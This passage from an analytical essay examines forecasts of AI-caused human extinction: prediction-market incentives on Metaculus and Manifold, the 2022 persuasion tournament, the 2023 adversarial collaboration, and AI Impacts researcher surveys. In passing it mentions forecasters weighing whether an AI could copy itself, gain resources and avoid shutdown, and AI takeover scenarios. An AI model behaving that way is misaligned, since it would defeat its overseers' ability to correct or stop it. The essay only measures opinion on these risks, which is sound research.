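The same formula can also keep a community forecast from moving. It weights forecasts by the order in which they arrive, not by their age, so if nobody visits a question for three years, its forecasts keep the same weights. On Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), forecasters estimate when the last person would die in that case. Between January and October 2025, the number of forecasters rose from 66 to 71 and the median moved from March 2046 to February 2046. The displayed date doesn't show whether opinion has settled or the first 66 forecasters have forgotten about the question.

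Rounding can hide real changes in a forecast or exaggerate small ones. The 2025 pages show decimals for values such as 0.3% but whole numbers from 1% upwards. If that was already the practice in March 2024, a displayed 2% meant anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and a displayed 1% anything from 0.95% to 1.5%. The apparent drop from 2% to 1% between March 2024 and January 2025 might then have been almost no change, or a fall of more than 60%.

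Scoring rules normally reward honest forecasts, but only if someone applies them whichever way the question turns out, and no one would be left to score these forecasts after extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who believes extinction has a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01 for entering 10%, but a perfect 0 for entering 0%. Growiec and Prettner relay a warning that Metaculus forecasts of extinction are probably too optimistic for this reason.

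A Metaculus user once said that the optimal strategy on jzima's question was to enter the lowest possible probability, and described the remark as "pseudo humorous". In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one reader took the joke as a serious sign of how people treat these questions. Another replied that almost nobody would bother to cheat for points they would collect at the end of the century. A rough calculation followed, which multiplied a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user is alive and a 15% chance that the user still cares. The chance of all three is about one in 10,000.

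The reply is convincing about cheating, but a prize too remote to tempt anyone into lying also won't motivate an afternoon of careful thought. That leaves curiosity, conscience and the wish to look sensible in public, which may well be enough for some forecasters. But these motives probably work better when someone first makes a forecast than five years later, when it is time to revise it.

### Why Manifold shows 14%

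On Manifold, traders buy YES or NO shares in a question, and the price of a YES share serves as the crowd's probability. Each share that turns out right pays one unit of mana, a play money that Manifold does not let users exchange for cash. In June 2026, James Dillard's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 had 814 traders and a price of 14%, seven times the last known value of Metaculus's AI question.

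Traders who think Manifold's 14% is far too high have almost no reason to push it down, so the price doesn't show that Manifold's users are seven times as worried. With YES at 14%, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can buy NO for 0.86 mana and collect 1 mana in 2100. That is a return of 16% over more than 73 years, or about 0.2% a year, and her mana is tied up all that time unless she finds a buyer. If she wants 5% a year and plans to hold the share until 2100, she shouldn't buy NO until the price of YES is above 97%.

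Traders who bet YES are worse off, because their shares pay out only when nobody is left to collect. (There are odd exceptions. A commenter on the Manifold market about 2030 pointed out that it counts only biological humans, so YES would pay if everyone had been uploaded into computers.) Being unable to collect discourages bets on extinction and should lower the price, while the long wait discourages bets against it. With so little incentive on either side, the price can stay almost anywhere the last few interested traders left it. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that such markets trade more like opinion polls, and a comment quoted alongside Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", in which the richest players count most. They lack the usual reason for trusting a market, which is that people who spot a wrong price can profit by correcting it.

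*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that in early 2025, Manifold's markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. The essay interprets this as a belief that little danger remains after 2060. That may be right, but the essay also notes that traders rarely bother with distant dates, and the prices would be the same if people answered "about one in eight" whatever the deadline. If the 2100 market in that list is Dillard's, it rose by less than 0.2 in log-odds over the next year or more. That made it much steadier than Metaculus's all-cause forecast, probably in large part because there was no profit in trading it.

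The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get around the problem with a market about extinction by 2030 that ends in 2027. If people are still alive then, the market closes without a winner and traders get their mana back. Until then, traders who think the price is too low can buy YES and sell at a profit if others come to agree. Worried traders can therefore profit before any extinction, but their profit depends on predicting what other traders will come to believe, which may have little to do with whether humanity goes extinct.

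In early 2025, Yudkowsky's market stood at 13%, while an ordinary market on the same date, created by the user Martin Randall, stood at 5%. The gap may exist because Yudkowsky's market offers better incentives to bet YES, or because people who share his views are more likely to find it. The prices are consistent with both explanations.

Some Manifold forecasts come from very few traders. *Conditional on the following events*, which appears to have had two, repeats lbiii's question under eight different assumptions, and in May 2026 its answers ran from 4% to 66%. Manifold describes its forecasts as within four percentage points of the true probability on average, a claim that can only rest on questions with known outcomes. That accuracy would be impressive for an election, but on a question about extinction, a four-point error would be at least as large as every value Metaculus has shown for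 either of its two questions.

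## Do forecasters change their numbers when they argue with each other?

People who already had a view on AI extinction hardly changed each other's minds in two serious attempts to get them to argue about it. A tournament that ran from June to October 2022 ended with the median superforecaster at 0.38% and the median AI expert at 3%. In the 2023 study, the sceptical and worried forecasters were also still far apart after eight weeks. An audience at Harvard did shift in about an hour in 2026, but most of the shift came from people who knew less about the subject.

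### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. (Accounts that swap these two numbers must be wrong, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction.) Good Judgment helped find the superforecasters. To find experts, the organisers advertised and contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk.

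The experts included well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. Only 29 AI experts answered the question about AI extinction. According to figures that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert median therefore partly reflects the views of people who were already interested in human extinction before they were asked about it.

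*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the discussion worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and participants debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. In a fourth stage, they could revise their forecasts one last time. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

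According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers awarded most of the money for things they could judge sooner. These were accuracy on nearer events, arguments that persuaded other participants, and correct guesses about what other participants would say. Rewarding guesses about other participants' answers is called "reciprocal scoring", and it relies on the assumption that if everybody is trying to work out the truth, the best guess about those answers is also a good guess about the truth.

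The people who best guessed others' forecasts gave lower risks from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. This might mean better forecasters worry less, but most superforecasters gave low numbers, so anyone who gave a low number and assumed others agreed would have scored well without special insight.

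### Where the numbers ended up

| AI outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 1.84 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.09 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. It also found that superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. For extinction, however, the ratio between the two groups' medians was almost the same for both risks. The medians for extinction by nuclear war were 0.074% for superforecasters and 0.55% for the relevant experts, a ratio of 7.4. People who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may be less about AI than about how easily humanity could die out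 from any cause.

Forecasters within each group also disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Some superforecasters entered zero for AI extinction. Among the others, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, and at least a tenth of all superforecasters gave less than one chance in five million. Two of the 29 AI experts gave answers far below the rest. The other 27 were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, so many experts were closer to the typical superforecaster than to the most worried experts.

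Yet the medians had narrow confidence intervals, which puzzled a reader of the announcement. For extinction from all causes, the upper bound of the 95% interval was only about twice the lower bound among superforecasters, and five times the lower bound among specialists in existential risk generally.

Such an interval shows how much the median might have differed if the organisers had drawn another sample of similar people, not how widely opinions varied. With 88 answers sorted from lowest to highest, the usual 95% interval runs from about the 35th to the 54th. It would be the same even if the 34 answers below that range were all one in a trillion and the 34 above it were all 90%. Rounding narrows the interval further because many people choose the same round number. If the 35th and 54th answers are both 1%, the interval has zero width.

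### Why nobody budged

In comments under the announcement, several participants blamed the format. One said they had never learned much from strangers in a comment thread and kept wishing for calls. Another spent about 90 minutes on one early pandemic forecast. He often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and he thought teams of three to five would have worked better.

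Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that participants had to divide their efforts at persuasion among too many questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. In the account Astral Codex Ten quotes, his main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He referred that person to a book on the subject.

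Many participants also dropped out, including 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts, so by the later stages the sceptics had fewer experts to argue with. Dropouts can also make a median look steadier than it is. If 19% of the 89 superforecasters left, about 72 remained, but the data contain 88 answers on AI extinction. The median therefore seems to include the last forecasts of people who had left and could not update them in response to later arguments.

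A participant who had suggested that attrition mattered later wrote that other causes were stronger. He suspected that experts overrated the risks and superforecasters underrated them, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Another commenter argued that a forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd choice for a busy academic, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. This commenter proposed personality tests to check.

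The reading material might have kept some forecasters from changing their estimates. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. Those estimates could have drawn the experts towards their 3%, although the superforecasters had the same list and ended up far from those figures.

Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, suggest that participants may have changed their forecasts so little because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and feel freer to do so when no result is likely to embarrass them. They write that the lack of movement would be harder to explain if participants were weighing weak evidence about the distant future as probability theory prescribes. They offer two observations in support of their explanation. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but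 not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

Neither observation is conclusive. An unbiased forecaster who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would give a low number for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Forecasters who overestimate other people's worry may just spend their time around worried people. McCluskey admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant topic, that he had mostly forgotten about smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype. Both observations also concern only the worried forecasters, and the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

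Disagreement about how soon AI will be powerful explains only part of the gap. McCluskey guessed that about half of it came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure.

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so later news might have changed forecasts that discussion had not. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute called back a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most did not want to change their forecasts. Metaculus's forecast of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023. After reading the tournament's results, the blog's author lowered his estimate of the chance of AI extinction from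 33% to between 20% and 25%. He refused to go lower because the tournament's own participants had not deferred to each other either.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute then tried again with fewer people and much more help, using an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, partly to test the complaints about thin discussion.

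The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% and argued well for that forecast. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

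Participants received an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and had three sessions in which they could question experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the opposing view. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

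| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, start | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. In log-odds it shrank by about 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so measured by the mean, they moved slightly away from the other group.

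Much of the movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. One of these three went from 60% to 30% and said this was part of the reason. Of the other three, one better understood how often species died out after humans arrived, one now thought a takeover more likely to leave people alive, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

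The participants seem to have understood each other. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that killing everybody is hard and that commercial pressure might make AI companies careless. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's first argument, that *survival* would require many things to go right, was missing from the sceptics' list of arguments for the concerned position. The sceptics' own main argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. A forecaster who starts from one of these arguments will probably end up with a very different number from a forecaster who starts from the other.

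In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that critics can always ask for more engagement, but that he saw no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would agree after 1,000. That seems fair, although the concerned group put in well under half as many hours as the sceptics. The study had 11 people on each side, all chosen because they disagreed, so it also can't show how easily someone with an intermediate view would change their forecast.

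### Would events before 2030 settle it?

Participants also searched for "cruxes", events whose outcomes would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a useful crux. A concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these forecasts average to 25%. For at least half the people in each group, at least one question was about this informative or more so. But learning the answer would give her only 5–10% as much information as learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

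One of the best cruxes for bringing the sides together was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

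That average is small mainly because the sceptics thought the finding so unlikely. Karger said that they gave it about a 1% chance, but that if it happened they would raise their forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to about 1%. Sceptics can therefore be quite willing to change their minds and still expect to give nearly the same number in 2030. The forecasters considered events one at a time, so the study can't show how far several surprises together would change their forecasts.

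Mostly different developments would change the two sides' forecasts. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were about progress in making AI safe, and a war between major powers also ranked high. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power. Both sides cared a lot about whether their own peers would change their minds. The organisers think this is most likely because a respected colleague's change of view would signal surprising new evidence. If so, that is sensible, but a group whose members all wait for each other can leave its forecasts unchanged for a long time.

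### Different starting points

Both sides expected very capable AI but disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

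The two sides nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Rodriguez took this to mean that even sceptics aren't confident that things will go well and mainly expect trouble to take longer. That is partly right. If the yearly risk were constant, a 30% risk over a thousand years would mean a 2.7% risk by 2100, which is compatible with the sceptics' 1% chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity by then. But the thousand-year question included much milder outcomes than existential catastrophe, so the similar answers don't show that the two sides agree about extinction.

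The two groups based their forecasts on different ideas about what normally happens. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see demonstrations.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that difference. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on this one, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory, because there is no past case to cite. A third accepted this but thought it didn't help, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. This reader added that an argument a group of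 proven forecasters doesn't find persuasive is probably not good enough.

That last point would be stronger if the sceptics' record clearly carried over to AI. But superforecasters and experts scored about equally overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

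Different starting points explain the forecasters' continued disagreement better than poor discussion does, because much better discussion produced hardly any more agreement. Confirmation seeking is harder to rule out. People who can restate an argument fairly may still give it too little weight because they dislike its conclusion, and a written summary won't show that.

Lack of knowledge is another possible reason for low forecasts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who know least are also the least worried. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people read about them. Lack of knowledge can't explain the low forecasts of the 2023 sceptics, who had spent weeks on those arguments.

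### One evening at Harvard

People without a settled view are easier to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

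In the survey, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The question had no end date, so the answers can't be compared directly with forecasts of extinction before 2100. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed the survey both before and after.

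The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but much of that 20-point rise comes from the width of the ranges. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, percentage points |
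|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two of the ten experts changed their forecasts, so their average means little, but the pattern in the other rows is much clearer. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers after one hour on the subject. Superforecasters and researchers had spent months on it without agreeing.

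The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and its average before the talk was already three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Before the event, familiarity had no clear link with worry within this audience. Afterwards, the least familiar people were the most worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found the reverse among AI experts. Some attendees may have given a higher number out of politeness. The second survey also came straight after the event, too early to show whether the change would last a month. Soares was the speaker and an author of the study. No comparison group heard a sceptic instead, and a good sceptical speaker might well have lowered the same newcomers' estimates.

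## Have surveys of AI researchers changed from one round to the next?

The median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean answer fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, so opinion shifted even though the median did not. The question has no deadline, so none of these figures is a forecast for the period before 2100.

### The same question since 2012

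Polls on the subject go back at least to 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists answered questions about machine intelligence. About half of those who gave an opinion on the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own from 2012 and 2013, in which they asked for probabilities.

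They asked people to assume that machines would some day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has used nearly the same question since 2016. Its version gives human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome and assumes machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in a journal in October 2025. It reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those of the 2016 survey and one that another team ran in 2019.

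| Survey | People invited | Replies | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Attendees of AI conferences, Greek AI researchers, 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 (31%) | – | 18% | – |
| 2016 | Authors at two leading AI conferences | at least 259 (over 15%) | 5% | – | – |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 (20%) | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at those conferences | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% | 48% |
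| 2023 | Authors at those two and four other venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Extinction is only an example in this question, so respondents could also count other disasters. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

The 18% from 2012–13 is twice the 2023 average, but most of that difference probably comes from the choice of people. Müller and Bostrom's four groups gave very different answers:

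| Group | Replied | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on human-level AI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |
| Greek association of published AI researchers | 26 of 250 (10%) | 6% |

The last two groups most resemble the later samples, and their averages are close to the 9% of 2023, so there is little sign that published AI researchers became less worried over that decade. The more worried a group was, the higher its response rate, which raised the overall average. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would give an average of about 12%.

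### What moved between 2022 and 2023

The mean fell from 14% to 9%, a ratio of 0.64, or a change of −0.50 in log-odds. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell by ten percentage points, though one respondent in ten still gave 25% or more in 2023. The average probability of extreme outcomes in general, good ones included, also fell slightly, so researchers seem to have moved towards the middle of the scale.

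The change in results between rounds probably doesn't come from the change in sample, even though AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six. In 2023, 58% of respondents had published at the original two, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

The effect of incomplete questionnaires is harder to rule out. In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished the survey, and 559 of 738 answered the question about long-run effects. In 2023, 95% finished. If unworried researchers were more likely to quit in 2022, that year's mean was too high and some of the fall doesn't reflect a change in opinion.

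Two direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment also showed no such fall. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, report that the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the first and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the second. Only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, so the change has a margin of error of about four points, but a five-point fall would probably still have shown up. The safest conclusion is that researchers became less inclined to predict extremes when dividing up 100%, and that their view of extinction barely changed.

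Researchers' views changed more between 2016 and 2022. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%, and then to 70% in 2023.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by late 2025. The political writer Richard Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance to extinction or extreme disempowerment, a quarter gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. It is unclear which survey he means. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined the analysis of AI Impacts' existing rounds in December 2024, so the figures might not come from a new survey.

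The 10% figure is not evidence that the risk estimate had doubled. Hanania's outcome is closer to AI Impacts' direct questions than to its question about long-run effects, and one of those direct questions already had a median of 10% in both 2022 and 2023.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that surveyed researchers were far more engaged with near-term and medium-term harms than with existential risk. That is consistent with a median of 5%, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still spend more time worrying about fake videos. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any of the other ten dangers listed.

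The newest survey dates from autumn 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The survey appears to be a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 9.7% of them expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative and 48.5% expected it to be fairly or very good.

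The Cybernews poll can't extend the AI Impacts series, because its 9.7% and the 9% mean from 2023 measure different things. The 9.7% is the share of respondents, ten people, who chose "extremely negative" as their answer. A researcher who gave extinction a 30% chance and a golden age 70% would probably have chosen a good outcome and so would not appear in that figure, but AI Impacts' mean would include the full 30%.

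### Why the median sticks at 5%

People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, and this question makes that more likely because 100% is easiest to divide among five outcomes in fives and tens. Grace and colleagues' preprint reports the median for each outcome in seven overlapping groups of 2023 respondents, defined by workplace, region and how much they had thought about the subject. Of those 35 medians, 32 are multiples of five, and all seven for "extremely bad" are exactly 5%.

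When many respondents give the same round number, the median can stay the same even if some of them change their answers. In 2023, about 42% of respondents gave a probability below 5%, about 20% gave one from 5% to just under 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. The median would have stayed in the 5% to 10% range unless another 8% of respondents had answered below that range or another 12% had answered above it.

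The 2022 median was much closer to changing. Of the 559 answers, 48% were 10% or more, and if about a dozen more of them had been, the median would have been 10%. The surveys would then have shown the median halving in a year, even though almost all the answers were the same.

Clustering of answers can also exaggerate a difference between surveys. The 2019 median of 2% is far below the others, but up to half of the respondents could still have given 5% or more, compared with 58% in 2023. Two groups of researchers could differ by that much and still hold broadly similar views.

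Medians on other subjects in these surveys are just as steady. Researchers estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically after human-level AI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median was 20% for a speedup within two years and 80% for one within 30 years. The steady 5% is therefore not a sign that researchers hold an especially firm view about extinction.

Drawing a new sample for each survey also hides changes in individual researchers' estimates that cancel out. Suppose that after the release of ChatGPT, 20 out of 100 researchers raised their estimates from 1% to 10% and 20 others lowered theirs from 10% to 1%. The median, the mean and the share above any threshold would not change, even though two fifths of the group had changed their estimates tenfold. AI Impacts invites people who published in the previous year, so newcomers' answers could also offset a change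 among established researchers.

### Are worried researchers likelier to respond?

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the 5% figure would overstate what researchers in general believe.

The organisers tried to prevent this by describing the topic in their invitation only as the future of AI progress and by paying each participant $50. But the invitation named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients who looked further could have guessed that the survey would ask about extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything. Some of them may have left because of the subject, but AI Impacts thinks many left before reaching the third page, where extinction first came up.

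Only 5% of the people who started the 2023 survey didn't finish it. AI Impacts considered a worst case in which these people were the least worried of all, and another 5% who were equally unworried skipped the extinction question. The median estimate would still have been 5%. This argument doesn't work for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents didn't finish.

The organisers also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median chance of extinction or disempowerment of 10%, compared with 5% for the others, so the lower response rate in Asia would, if anything, reduce the overall result.

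The most useful check is the median among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, because they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot. Only about one respondent in ten called it a particular interest. A small group of worried enthusiasts therefore can't have produced the overall median of 5%.

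A milder bias could still have raised the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everybody AI Impacts contacted would be below 5%. None of the checks could detect this ten-point difference, because they compare jobs and locations, not opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave tens of thousands of people a link to explain why if they declined. Twelve used it, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research.

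Müller and Bostrom tried a more direct method, writing personally to 28 people who had not replied and pressing them to answer. Three did, and Müller and Bostrom compared their dates for human-level AI with everyone else's, but not their other answers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

If the bias is mild and constant, it matters less for the trend than for the level, because it would raise the median by a similar amount in every round. The level is more fragile because the median is at the edge of a cluster of answers. The median among all researchers could easily be 2% or 3%, but for it to be near zero, non-respondents would have to differ greatly from the respondents who had barely considered the subject.

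### Earlier dates without a higher risk

The long-run question is about what will happen if human-level AI arrives at some point, so respondents could be thinking of 2060 or 2600. Most of the direct extinction questions have no deadline either. The exception is a 2023 version about the next 100 years, for which the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. That period runs to 2123, and the question also includes permanent disempowerment.

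Researchers' expected dates for human-level AI moved far more than their risk estimates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date by which machines could take over every occupation also moved between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116. Different people answered in those two years, but Grace and colleagues found that sampling error was unlikely to explain the shift in either date.

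The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. In 2023, researchers who named a year for each probability expected a wait of 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year expected 34. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. But even 34 years was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined estimate of 37 years.

The dates moved while the risk stayed steady partly because the answers were pooled differently. To get the dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so anyone who expected AI sooner made the date earlier. The 5% risk is a median of round numbers. The averages for both changed. Researchers thought human-level AI was closer, yet they gave a lower chance to an extremely bad result.

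That combination is consistent because the risk question assumes that human-level AI will arrive. Having less time to prepare is a reason to raise the estimate, but using systems like ChatGPT may have convinced some researchers that advanced AI would be easier to manage than they had feared. The surveys can't show how much either consideration mattered.

Even if researchers' estimate of the risk from AI over all time stays the same, the risk it implies before 2100 can grow because they expect human-level AI sooner. Suppose the estimate is 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and any disaster would come 50 years after human-level AI. Then only AI that arrives by 2050 could cause a disaster this century. In the 2022 forecast, the chance of arrival by 2050 was below 50%, which makes the risk before 2100 a little under 2.5%. In the 2023 forecast, that chance was above 50%, which raises the risk to a little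 over 2.5%.

Expected dates may well have moved further since. In the October 2026 poll, 22% of researchers said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and another 19% expected it within three to five. Cybernews defined AGI as AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much easier standard to meet than AI Impacts' standard of beating human workers at everything.

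## What do expert panels and AI forecasters say in 2026?

In mid-2026, the median expert on a standing panel put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5%. That September, the median forecast from four AI models for the same outcome was 12.3%. Both figures include catastrophes short of extinction. A personal estimate that made headlines the same month put the chance that AI kills everybody within ten years above 10%.

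### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

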